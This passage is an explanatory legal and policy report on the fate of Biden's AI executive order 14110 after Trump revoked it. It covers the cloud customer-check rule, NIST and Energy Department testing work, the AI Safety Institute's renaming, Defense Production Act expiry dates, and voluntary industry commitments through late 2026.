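| Checks by foreign resellers | Biden's order, section 4.2(d) | The explicit instruction | Probably, with some redrafting |
| Reports on AI training | Biden's order, section 4.2(c) | The instruction, the specific grant of power in section 4.2(e) and the default size threshold | Doubtful |
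| Special measures | Executive Order 13984, section 2 | Nothing | Yes |

Whether Trump's order already covered checks by foreign resellers is a close call. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) credited Biden with extending the customer checks to resellers abroad, and BIS wrote that it was including them "As directed in E.O. 14110". Trump ordered Commerce to make providers verify any foreign person "that obtains an Account", and a reseller's customer would normally have an account with the reseller. But Trump also wrote that foreign resellers make it easier to evade detection, and he asked Commerce to set out how providers must verify any foreign "lessee or sub-lessee", a term whose ordinary meaning includes a reseller's customer.

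Section 7(a) of the 2021 order also lets the Secretary use all of the president's IEEPA powers as needed to carry out the order's purposes. Together, these passages would probably allow BIS to make US providers responsible for checks on their resellers' customers. BIS would have to rewrite its explanation, and it might have to require the provider to verify those customers, with the reseller doing the work on the provider's behalf.

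The 2021 order is a much weaker basis for the AI reports, because it never mentions AI. BIS could argue that a report about a training run is a record of a foreign transaction that might later help someone carry out a cyberattack, citing section 7(a) again and Trump's statement that the order "provides authority to impose record-keeping obligations with respect to foreign transactions". But the order defines malicious cyber-enabled activities as ones that "seek to compromise or impair" computer systems or the information on them. Training a model does not in itself do that, and most foreign customers who train large models presumably have no such aim. Providers would also have had to send these reports to Commerce without being asked, which goes further than keeping records for investigators to request. A court would probably have wanted a clearer grant of power, such as the one Biden gave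 in section 4.2(e).

BIS's proposed list of legal authorities for the regulations cites IEEPA, the National Emergencies Act, Trump's 2021 order and a 2019 order on technology supply chains, but omits Biden's order. The omission looks like an oversight, because BIS wrote in the same notice that Biden's order "provides the Department with authority" to require the AI reports. Someone defending the reports after the revocation could still argue from the omission that BIS had never needed Biden's order, but such a list only records an agency's powers and cannot add to them.

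The cloud rule needed Biden's order for the AI reports but not for the customer checks or special measures, so Gibson Dunn's statement that the rule "relied significantly" on the order was right only about the reports. A president could restore the missing authority without going to Congress by issuing a new order under the same emergency, as long as that emergency remained in force.

### An unfinished rule

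Trump's 2021 order gave the Department of Commerce, which includes the Bureau of Industry and Security, until 18 July 2021 to propose the customer checks. Commerce missed that deadline. On 24 September 2021, it published an advance notice requesting views before there was any draft text. It received 21 comments, then took more than two years to produce a proposal.

BIS may have finished a first draft before Biden's order existed. *OMB Approves BIS Cyber-Enabled Activities NPRM* (2024), a post on the blog Chemical Facility Security News, reports that the White House's regulatory office approved the proposal on 19 January 2024. It gives BIS's submission date as 16 August 2024, which is after the approval and evidently a misprint for 2023. If so, BIS submitted the proposal more than two months before Biden signed his order and presumably added the AI provisions during the review. This evidence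 is thin, but it fits with the 2021 notice, which concerned only Trump's order.

BIS published the proposal one day after Biden's deadline for the AI reports and about three months before his deadline for the reseller checks. The comment period closed on 29 April 2024, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). Neither president had set a deadline for a final rule.

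The January 2024 document was a proposed rule, though some websites describe it as final. The Federal Register's data file for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) notice classifies it as a proposed rule and gives the action as "Proposed rule; request for comments." BIS also called it a notice of proposed rulemaking in its press release of the same day, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024). Steptoe told clients that it did not "impose any immediate obligations on industry". The draft is easy to mistake for a final rule because BIS wrote it in the language of a rule in force, with "must" in nearly every paragraph.

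Even a quick final rule might not have required customer checks before the order was revoked. BIS expected to give companies up to a year after publication to set up their programs and bring their foreign resellers into compliance. If it had published a final rule on 30 April 2024, the day after comments closed, some providers could still have been preparing in January 2025. BIS did not clearly offer the same extra time for the AI reports.

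The proposed rule was still not final after the revocation. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database, described it as "not yet enacted or otherwise finalized" in a copy collected on 18 March 2025. Trump's freeze on new rules had covered it since January 2025.

BIS does not appear to have issued or withdrawn the rule since then. The Department of Commerce left this rule and the reporting rule out of its 2026 statement of regulatory priorities. In that statement, Commerce said that the Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services, the BIS office that would have run the cloud rule, reviews transactions in technology linked to foreign adversaries, but did not mention checks on cloud customers. The rule may still be among BIS's less urgent plans.

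Biden's officials also tried to control foreign use of American cloud services through the chip export rule of January 2025. According to the National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*, that rule restricted cloud services for Chinese AI development, but BIS has since stopped enforcing it. The simplest way for BIS to finish the proposed cloud rule would be to drop the AI reports and keep the customer checks and special measures. It would still have to answer the 2024 comments, including the complaint that nobody could tell which companies counted as cloud providers.

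## Measures addressed to agencies and voluntary for developers

Biden's order also directed agencies to write safety guidance, build tests for dangerous capabilities, study open models and promote the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. None of this work imposed a legal duty on AI developers, and agencies had finished much of it by January 2025, though accounts of the revocation often count it among the losses. The table lists the tasks as set out in the order.

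| Section | Who had to act | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1(a) | NIST | Guidelines on safe development and red-team testing | 26 July 2024 |
| 4.1(b) | Department of Energy | A plan for tools and facilities to test AI models | 26 July 2024 |
| 4.4(b) | White House science office, then agencies that fund research | A framework for screening DNA orders, then a funding condition | 27 April 2024 for the framework; 180 days later for the condition |
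| 4.6 | Commerce | A report on models with openly published weights | 26 July 2024 |
| 4.8 | Two senior White House advisers | A proposed national security memorandum | 26 July 2024 |

In October 2024, the White House announced that agencies had completed every action due in the order's first year, more than a hundred of them. Axios' *Biden administration hits AI executive order deadlines* (2024) had suggested that the order would be much harder for Trump to repeal if agencies finished most of the tasks first. Trump repealed it on his first day in office, but there was less to undo because the agencies had already finished this work.

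### Finished documents

NIST released five products on the day of its deadline, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*. Three were finished documents. The Generative AI Profile lists 12 risks, such as easier cyberattacks and the spread of false information, and just over 200 actions developers can take to manage them. A supplement to NIST's guidance on secure software recommends checking training data for signs of tampering. The third is a plan for working with other countries on AI standards. NIST also released Dioptra, free software that measures how much an attack worsens an AI system's performance, and a draft on the misuse of dual-use models.

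The three documents NIST called final were guidance, not final rules. A developer could have ignored all 200 actions in the profile without breaking any law by doing so.

Biden told the Commerce Department to consult the public about the risks and benefits of AI models whose weights are published, and to send him a report with policy recommendations. Anyone can modify such a model and remove its safeguards, but outside researchers can also study and improve it. The department said in October 2024 that it had released the report, drawing on hundreds of public comments. The report placed no new duty on developers who published weights, because a recommendation to the president has no legal force until someone with the power to act adopts it.

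Revoking the order did not withdraw these documents, though Trump could tell agencies to stop using them. Anyone who had downloaded Dioptra could keep running it. Robusto of Americans for Responsible Innovation expected the finished projects to survive unless the new administration objected to particular ones. He thought continuing programs and guidelines were more vulnerable.

### Screening of DNA orders

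Companies make DNA to sequences that laboratories specify, and those sequences could include parts of a dangerous virus. Screening means checking the sequence and the customer before supplying the DNA. The executive order covers screening because Biden's officials thought AI could substantially increase the risk of misuse.

Section 4.4(b) of the order involved some compulsion, but only through research funding. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy was to write a framework that would "encourage" synthetic DNA manufacturers to screen. Agencies that fund life-sciences research then had 180 days to require, as a condition of funding, that recipients buy synthetic DNA from manufacturers that followed the framework. A manufacturer could still have refused to screen, but it would have lost federally funded customers. An AI developer would have had to comply only if it received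 such funding.

The condition probably bound nobody on 20 January 2025. Agencies had until 24 October 2024 to adopt it, if the science office met its deadline for the framework, but it appears to have applied to researchers only from 26 April 2025, three months after the revocation. In May 2025, Trump ordered the science office to revise or replace the framework.

### The national security memorandum

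Biden's order left policy on military and intelligence uses of AI to a later memorandum. Section 4.8 told two of the president's advisers to prepare it, and Biden issued it on 24 October 2024. The memorandum gave instructions to agencies. According to the Commerce Department, it made the US AI Safety Institute, a small body within NIST, the center of the government's testing of advanced models. It also told the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration to lead tests of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risks, according to the department's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024).

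Revoking the order did not revoke the memorandum, because the memorandum was a separate presidential document. Biden's order on AI data centers, printed in the Federal Register (2025) three days before the revocation, cites Executive Order 14110 and the memorandum, officially designated "NSM-25", as separate documents. Robusto wrote in the week of the revocation that the memorandum remained "in play", although much of it relied on the institute's work. The review of past AI actions that Trump ordered that week could still have led to changes. In the meantime, agencies still had a presidential instruction for much of their testing work.

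### Unfinished guidance on dual-use models

NIST's main guidance on testing dangerous models was still a draft when Trump revoked the order. The second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), came out on 15 January, five days before the revocation. It gives developers seven objectives, including protecting a model from theft, measuring the risk that people will misuse it and reducing that risk before deployment. It focuses on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools already make possible.

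NIST described all of its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* as "voluntary guidelines" and left organizations to meet the objectives "in a manner they deem appropriate". According to the document, more than 70 experts commented on the first draft. In response, NIST added appendices on cyber, chemical and biological misuse and adapted its advice for developers of open models.

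NIST's guidance could still have gained some legal weight through the compulsory reports, because the order tied it to the red-team results that companies had to include. A finished version could have changed which results Commerce asked for. NIST had only a draft in January 2025, so the order's interim list of topics apparently still applied.

The revocation removed only one of three bases that NIST had cited for the draft. The other two were the National AI Initiative Act and the national security memorandum's instruction that the AI Safety Institute issue guidance on testing dual-use models and managing their risks. NIST did not immediately stop work. On its web page for the draft, updated on 4 February 2025, it still invited comments until 15 March.

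NIST does not appear to have finished the guidance since then. The second draft is the latest version in NIST's list of publications by the institute and its successors, which runs to November 2026. NIST still had a statute to work under, so new priorities are a more likely explanation than a loss of legal authority.

### The Energy Department's tests

Section 4.1(b) directed the Department of Energy to develop tools for checking whether AI models could produce outputs that posed nuclear, biological, chemical or infrastructure threats. The tools had to work on models somewhat more capable than those then available. The department also had to develop safeguards against these threats and consult private AI laboratories. It had to carry out its plan for this work only as far as the law and its budget allowed.

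Axios reported that the Department of Energy had expanded its testbeds, facilities for rigorous, repeatable tests, by July 2024. The department's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* says that the department makes them available to other agencies and collaborates on red-team tests for risks such as weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks.

In August 2024, the Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) with NIST divided the testing between the two agencies. The department would lead both classified and unclassified tests for nuclear and radiological threats. NIST would lead unclassified tests for a wider range of dangers, including cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI. NIST would also "lead negotiations with AI model companies for model access", a sign that the government expected to test models with their developers' consent.

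The agreement between the Energy Department and NIST does not legally bind even those two agencies. It runs for five years, until August 2029, but either agency can leave with 30 days' notice. The Energy Department entered it under the 1977 statute that created the department, and NIST under its own statutes, so the revocation of Biden's order did not end it.

The Energy Department has continued to build AI testing tools under Trump. One new platform helps energy companies assess the security of AI models, and the department describes it as part of Trump's Genesis Mission to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The department says another tool, Stormbreaker, tests language models and AI agents under changing conditions. Some tests developed under Biden may no longer be in use, but the department evidently did not need his order to continue this kind of work.

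### Why the AI Safety Institute survived

The revocation seemed to threaten the AI Safety Institute more than any other part of this work. Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025) reported the next day that the institute's future was in doubt. The institute then had about 30 employees. The Commerce Department had encouraged people to associate the institute with the order by announcing it within days of Biden's signature and later listing it among the order's achievements.

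Biden's order had not created the AI Safety Institute. Robusto explained that Commerce had set it up within NIST under "longstanding Commerce authorities", and that its staff could continue unless Trump told Commerce to change course. Commerce cited provisions of NIST's statutes for the institute's joint work with the Energy Department. NIST did not need the power to compel anyone, because it was publishing advice and testing models that developers had agreed to share.

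On 29 August 2024, the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their models, according to EA Crux Project's *US AISI*. These voluntary agreements let government staff test the models themselves, whereas the compulsory reports covered tests that the companies had run. Cochrane's complaint about closed-door access to powerful models fits these agreements better than it fits section 4.2(a). The revocation did not cancel the agreements.

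The institute was more exposed to a change of policy at Commerce. Members of both parties had sponsored bills to authorize and fund it, and more than 45 companies and other organizations had supported authorizing it. But Congress had not passed such a law when the order was revoked, so a Commerce Secretary could reorganize the institute without a vote of Congress.

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute's guidelines had never been binding. The center stayed within NIST and remained responsible for making voluntary agreements with developers. It was to focus on demonstrable risks, such as those involving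 cybersecurity and biological or chemical weapons. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name.

The center announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes duties almost identical to those Lutnick announced in 2025.

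The center's position within the government is less secure than that continuity suggests. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, said that the center had no permanent leader, received $10 million a year and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Later that month, however, the center published a new draft on measuring the extra help AI gives its users, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which was open for comment until 22 February 2027.

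## What revoking the order changed in law

Revoking Executive Order 14110 immediately canceled Biden's instructions to the Commerce Department, but it probably did not release any company from a legal duty. The two proposed rules had never created one. The 2024 survey rested on a statute, a delegation and a set of regulations, all of which Trump left in place. A developer that still owed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a survey response on 19 January 2025 very likely still owed it a week later.

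### Three documents in four days

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 by signing Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. Section 2 of the new order lists 78 orders and memoranda from Biden's presidency, including Executive Order 14110 as item (ggg). The revocation consists only of that entry, with no exceptions or later end date, so all of Executive Order 14110, including section 4.2, lost its force when Trump signed.

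In Section 3 of the same document, Trump told the directors of two White House policy councils to review all actions agencies had taken under the listed orders and to "rescind, replace, or amend" them as appropriate. He would not have needed this review if revoking the orders had also ended those actions. He also told his national security adviser to review Biden's national security memoranda, including the AI memorandum of October 2024, and to recommend within 45 days which to rescind.

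A separate memorandum issued the same day imposed the regulatory freeze. Agencies could not propose or issue a rule without approval from an official Trump had appointed or designated. They had to withdraw any unpublished rule they had sent to the Office of the Federal Register. For published rules that had not taken effect, they only had to consider a 60-day delay, until 21 March. The memorandum defined rules to include proposals, so BIS needed approval for any further step on the reporting rule or the cloud rule. But the freeze canceled neither proposal and did not change rules already in effect, such as BIS's survey regulations.

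Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025). Section 5 required three White House advisers to immediately review all "policies, directives, regulations, orders, and other actions" that agencies had taken under Biden's order and identify any that conflicted with the new policy of sustaining American dominance in AI. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law", or propose doing so. If an agency could not finish at once, it had to grant whatever exemptions the existing rules allowed.

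The words "or propose" matter because an agency often cannot end a regulation without first publishing a proposal to do so. The instruction on exemptions let agencies lighten a regulation's burden immediately, while that slower process was under way.

Executive Order 14179 did not revoke Biden's Executive Order 14110, which had been revoked three days earlier. No clause in the later order revokes it, and section 5 refers to it as already "revoked". People often name Executive Order 14179 as the revoking document because its opening section says "This order revokes certain existing AI policies and directives" and section 5 is headed "Implementation of Order Revocation". The difference affects the date on which Commerce's instructions ended and how one reads section 5, which sets out what to do after a revocation and would make little sense as the revocation itself.

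Section 6 of Executive Order 14179 also limits the order's effect by preserving agencies' legal authority and giving outsiders no right to enforce the order in court. A developer that had not answered its survey could therefore have asked BIS to withdraw it under section 5, but could not have sued BIS for failing to do so. If the advisers reached a decision about the survey, they do not appear to have published it.

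The government's own AI policies are an example of the process. Biden's budget office had issued two memoranda, M-24-10 and M-24-18, on how agencies should use and buy AI. Trump gave the office 60 days to revise them "as necessary", and it issued replacements on 3 April 2025. The original memoranda remained in place until then, more than ten weeks after the order was revoked.

### What ends with an order and what does not

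Presidents can generally revoke or change their predecessors' executive orders, according to Richards's introduction to the subject for Congress. They need not ask for public comment first, because the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an "agency" bound by the Administrative Procedure Act. Once the order was revoked on 20 January 2025, the Secretary of Commerce no longer had to require reports from developers or keep the definitions of covered models and clusters up to date.

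Some orders bind private people directly, and revoking such an order lifts its restrictions at once. Trump's list included Executive Order 14115, in which Biden had used IEEPA, the statute behind the cloud rule, to block the US property of foreigners whom officials found responsible for violence in the West Bank. The prohibition was in the order itself, so it ended when Trump revoked the order, and the Treasury took the names off its sanctions list within days. Section 4.2 of the AI order contained only directions to the Secretary and a grant of power, with no such prohibition.

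A regulation is harder to remove than an executive order because an agency issues it under a statute, by a procedure set by Congress. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court wrote that agencies must "use the same procedures when they amend or repeal a rule" as when they issued it. They must also justify the change from the evidence, even when a new administration brings a new policy. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Court found that President Reagan's transportation officials had not adequately explained why they dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts.

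BIS had not finished the reporting rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. If a final rule had been in effect, the revocation would not have removed it from the Code of Federal Regulations. Developers planning very large training runs would have had to notify BIS on 15 April unless BIS had suspended or repealed the rule by then. Congress could also have voided a rule finished so late in Biden's term, but both houses would have had to pass a resolution and Trump would have had to sign it.

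Hunton Andrews Kurth asked what would happen to final rules based partly on the revoked order. Such rules generally stay in force until the agency repeals them or a court strikes them down, but a court is more likely to strike down a rule that has lost part of its legal basis. The cloud rule's AI reporting requirement would have been the most vulnerable, because the revocation withdrew the clearest authority for it. A provider facing a penalty could have argued that Commerce no longer had authority to demand new reports.

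The revocation probably did not cancel the survey, though this is less clear than it would be for a regulation. Biden's order explained why BIS was asking, but a company that refused to answer would have violated section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) and BIS's survey regulations.

*United States v. Hark* (1944) supports this reading. Prosecutors charged meat sellers with breaking a wartime price regulation that the government had revoked before the indictment. The Supreme Court let the prosecution go ahead because "revocation of the regulation does not repeal the statute" under which it was issued. A developer that had willfully ignored the survey would have had a weaker defense than those sellers, since BIS had not even revoked the regulations.

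The developer's one good reply would have been that BIS had presented the survey as carrying out section 4.2(a), which was no longer in force. A judge might then have asked why the government still needed the answers. BIS could have pointed to its other stated purpose, learning whether the defense industry could rely on American AI models, which did not depend on who was president. But BIS would have had to go to court to enforce the demand, and its officials were very unlikely to do so when they had just received an order to clear away obstacles to AI development.

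Davis Polk's statement that the repeal "nullifies" the reporting requirement is therefore right about Biden's instruction but probably wrong about any unanswered survey. This distinction made little practical difference to most companies, which had already answered and were waiting to see whether BIS would ask again.

When Trump revoked the order, he also did not tell BIS to return or destroy the answers it had already received. Those answers stayed confidential because section 705 of the Defense Production Act protected them, and that protection did not depend on Biden's order.

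### An actual rule, by contrast

BIS did issue one binding rule on frontier AI in Biden's last week, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published on 15 January 2025 and usually called the AI diffusion rule. It extended license requirements for exporting advanced AI chips to the whole world, with exceptions for close allies. It also required licenses to export the weights of the most capable closed models, those whose weights are unpublished. The threshold for those models was 10^26 training operations, the same as in Biden's AI order.

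This was an interim final rule, so it took effect without waiting for public comments, although companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it. BIS issued it under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so revoking Executive Order 14110 did not end it. The regulatory freeze did not end it either, because the rule had formally taken effect on 13 January.

The Trump administration had to deal with the AI Diffusion Rule separately. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary in charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told enforcement staff not to enforce it. BIS said it would publish a Federal Register notice formalizing the rescission and issue a replacement rule later.

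Such an announcement gives companies practical relief but does not change the text of a regulation. Congress has exempted export controls from the ordinary rulemaking procedure, so BIS could repeal the rule without asking for public comment, but it would still have to publish the repeal. Until then, exporters depend on BIS continuing not to enforce the rule. The government generally has five years to seek civil penalties, so a later administration could in theory seek them for exports made during the period of non-enforcement. An exporter would have a strong defense that BIS had said it would not enforce the rule.

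Trump revoked Biden's AI order in one line on his first day, but formally rescinding the rule was still only planned in September 2025, when BIS's regulatory agenda listed it. Commerce's statement of priorities for 2026 again included a BIS regulation on AI export controls. Neither listing shows a completed repeal. Unless BIS has since published one, the rule remains in the export regulations, though nobody enforces it.

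### Whether Commerce could send the survey again

Commerce could send a similar survey to AI developers without a new executive order or regulation. It would need current authority under section 705, a delegation of that authority, its survey regulations and a valid clearance from the White House office that reviews government forms, none of which the revocation removed.

The delegation of Defense Production Act (DPA) powers in Executive Order 13603, Obama's 2012 order, is secure for now. Trump's list of revocations in Executive Order 14148 covered actions from Biden's presidency, so it did not include the 2012 order. Trump has since amended that order instead of replacing it, which suggests that he does not intend to abandon it. According to *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026), he changed its delegations in September 2026 to let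 both departments use certain DPA powers over energy independently, after revising them earlier that year.

BIS also continues to run industrial surveys. On 16 November 2026, Newsroom America, a news service, carried a Pentagon announcement that the Defense and Commerce departments would survey about 500 manufacturers to learn what holds back additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing, in the defense industry. The subject is more conventional than AI safety, but BIS used the same method to survey AI developers in 2024.

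Reusing the old AI questionnaire word for word would be unwise. BIS must define the purpose of each inquiry, and that purpose could no longer be carrying out Biden's order. BIS would have to explain what the government wanted to know about the defense industrial base. That would not be difficult after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026.

BIS would also have to make sure that no agency already had adequate data. BIS has the answers from 2024, and the government's AI testing center has agreements that give it access to several developers' models. But answers about training plans go out of date quickly. A developer could therefore raise a stronger objection to questions about test results it had already shared with the center than to questions about its next computing cluster.

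The larger obstacle is policy. Trump has told agencies to remove measures that hinder American dominance in AI, and a compulsory survey on red-team tests would look like a revival of what he revoked. But Executive Order 14179 does not forbid one. If the White House wanted the information, perhaps to learn about a new class of dangerous cyber capability, BIS could survey developers under the same section of the same statute, although the statute itself has been less reliable.

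### The statute's expiry dates

Congress has never made the whole DPA permanent. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists at least 53 renewals since 1950 and four provisions that do not expire. Those four include the liability protection for companies that comply with an order under the Act, but not Section 705.

| Law | Date to which it extended the expiring provisions |
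|---|---|
| Defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 | 30 September 2025 |
| Public Law 119-37, November 2025 | 30 January 2026 |
| A later extension | 30 September 2026 |
| Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027 | 11 December 2026 |

Congress missed the first of these dates, and the expiring provisions lapsed from the end of September 2025 until the November law, which also ended a government shutdown. The previous lapse was in 1990 and 1991. Even if Trump had kept Biden's order and BIS had finished the reporting rule, the legal authority for the quarterly reports would have been in doubt for about six weeks, including when the 15 October 2025 notice was due.

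BIS's authority to collect information during a lapse in the Defense Production Act would have been in doubt. Section 705 lets the president collect information while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", so a government lawyer could have argued that the authority continued through the lapse. The objection is that Congress listed the provisions that outlast the Act's expiry date and did not include section 705.

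These two texts are difficult to reconcile. If section 705 ends on the same day as the rest, the two extra years mean nothing, and judges try to avoid interpretations that make part of a statute meaningless. Perhaps Congress meant the extra time for winding up, so that officials could check how companies had carried out earlier orders. That would cover a late answer to an old survey more easily than a new report on a training run planned for the following spring. No court appears to have decided this question for AI developers, who had no reason to raise it because nobody was demanding reports from them in October 2025.

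Under 1 U.S.C. 109, the expiry of a temporary law also does not cancel penalties already incurred, unless that law provides otherwise. A company that had willfully refused to answer in 2024 could not have avoided penalties by waiting for the DPA to expire.

The latest extension of the Defense Production Act (DPA) came in a stopgap spending law that the president signed on 2 September 2026. The law's DPA clause, printed in the Congressional Record of 1 September, only replaces one date with another. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) has the same wording in a draft of 2 August. The Senate passed the law by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

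Congress does not appear to have passed another extension as of early December 2026. If it does not pass one by 11 December, section 705 will lapse for the second time in fifteen months, and BIS will lose its clearest means of compelling an AI developer to answer questions.

### What the House bill would do to section 705

A pending bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 7688, would renew the expiring provisions for longer, to 30 September 2031. Three Republicans and two Democrats introduced it on 25 February 2026, and the House Committee on Financial Services approved it 41–0 in April. However, the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) found no matching Senate bill as of 13 August.

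In June, the sponsors of H.R. 7688 or their allies also filed an amendment to the annual defense bill that opens with the same text as H.R. 7688 (House Rules Committee, 2026). Neither version had become law when Congress passed the September stopgap. The stopgap amends section 717 of the DPA, which H.R. 7688 would have renumbered as section 315.

The bill would keep the power to collect information but narrow it. Section 705, which would become section 305, now covers information that is "necessary or appropriate, in his [the president's] discretion", to administering the Act. The bill would delete "or appropriate, in his discretion", leaving only what is necessary. It would make a similar change to the sentence on industry studies that Congress added in 2003. That sentence now lets the government collect information "in order to" perform a study, and the bill would limit this to information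 "essential" to the study.

The bill would remove the word "appropriate", which could matter a good deal to an AI developer. BIS's best argument for deference after *Loper Bright* depends on that word. Without it, a judge would ask whether the government needed each answer to administer the DPA, and would not have to defer to the president's view that the answer was useful.

Basic questions, such as who is training large models and on what equipment, would probably pass that test, because the government can hardly assess whether American industry could supply the armed forces with advanced AI without knowing the answers. Questions about a company's policy on pausing development or the role of its outside evaluators would be much harder to defend as essential, as would the open-ended request for "other information" in the proposed reporting rule. Mehra and other critics had wanted courts to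 read the present statute in roughly this way. The bill would partly write their reading into law, while confirming that the government may still compel answers.

The same bill raises the maximum fine for refusing to answer from $10,000 to $100,000, which would still hardly deter a frontier developer. It raises the fine for leaking confidential answers by the same amount. It also forbids using the section to obtain sensitive personal information, but that limit would seldom affect a survey of corporate training plans.

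The Congressional Research Service's account of information collection covers the fines and the privacy limit but does not mention the deleted words, which are the most important change for a frontier developer.

Two procedural changes would affect any future reporting rule. A company can now challenge an action under the DPA in a district court, but it would have to go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., instead. DPA regulations would also apparently lose their exemption from the ordinary federal rulemaking process, so BIS would normally have to wait 30 days before a final reporting rule took effect.

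Other parts of the bill treat AI as a matter of national defense. They would create a subcommittee on emerging technology within the committee that coordinates use of the DPA. When analyzing how new technology affects activities essential to the national defense, the subcommittee would have to consider AI, along with fields such as biotechnology and semiconductors. Members of the congressional committee that approved the bill evidently saw more of a connection between AI and defense than Representative Obernolte had in 2024, though their vote in 2026 cannot settle what Congress meant in 1950 or 2003.

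### The federal position in late 2026

The Trump administration has returned to frontier AI safety, but by asking developers to cooperate. In June 2026, Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary framework for testing AI models. On 29 September, he and leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments.

Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

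Developers have promised the White House more than section 4.2(a) required of them, since Biden did not tell any company to hire an auditor or set up a safety team. But the promise has less legal force. A company that refused to answer the 2024 survey risked prosecution, whereas neither the DPA nor BIS's regulations penalize a company that breaks its promise by having no auditor on 1 January 2027. That company might face legal trouble if it told customers or investors that it had kept the promise, because other laws forbid deceiving them.

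The accord also covers only the companies that agreed to it, whereas BIS can survey any company in the country that is likely to have relevant information. But a voluntary promise does not depend on a statute, so the auditors will be due on 31 December even if Congress lets the Defense Production Act lapse on the 11th.
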